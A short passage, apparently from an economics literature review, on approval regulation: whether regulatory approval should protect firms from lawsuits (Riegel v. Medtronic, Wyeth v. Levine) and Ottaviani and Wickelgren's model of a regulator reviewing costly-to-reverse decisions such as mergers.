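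Henry and colleagues' argument also bears on whether regulatory approval should protect companies from lawsuits. The US Supreme Court gave medical device makers this protection in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) but refused it to drug makers in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Henry and colleagues count drugs among products with large benefits to others, so the *Wyeth* decision is hard to reconcile with their model.

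Withdrawing approval may also be expensive, as when a competition authority tries to break up two companies that have merged. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a regulator that learns about an activity's effects only after it has begun, when reversing it is costly. They work out when the regulator should promise not to review its decision later. The case for a later review is stronger if the company can signal what it privately knows.
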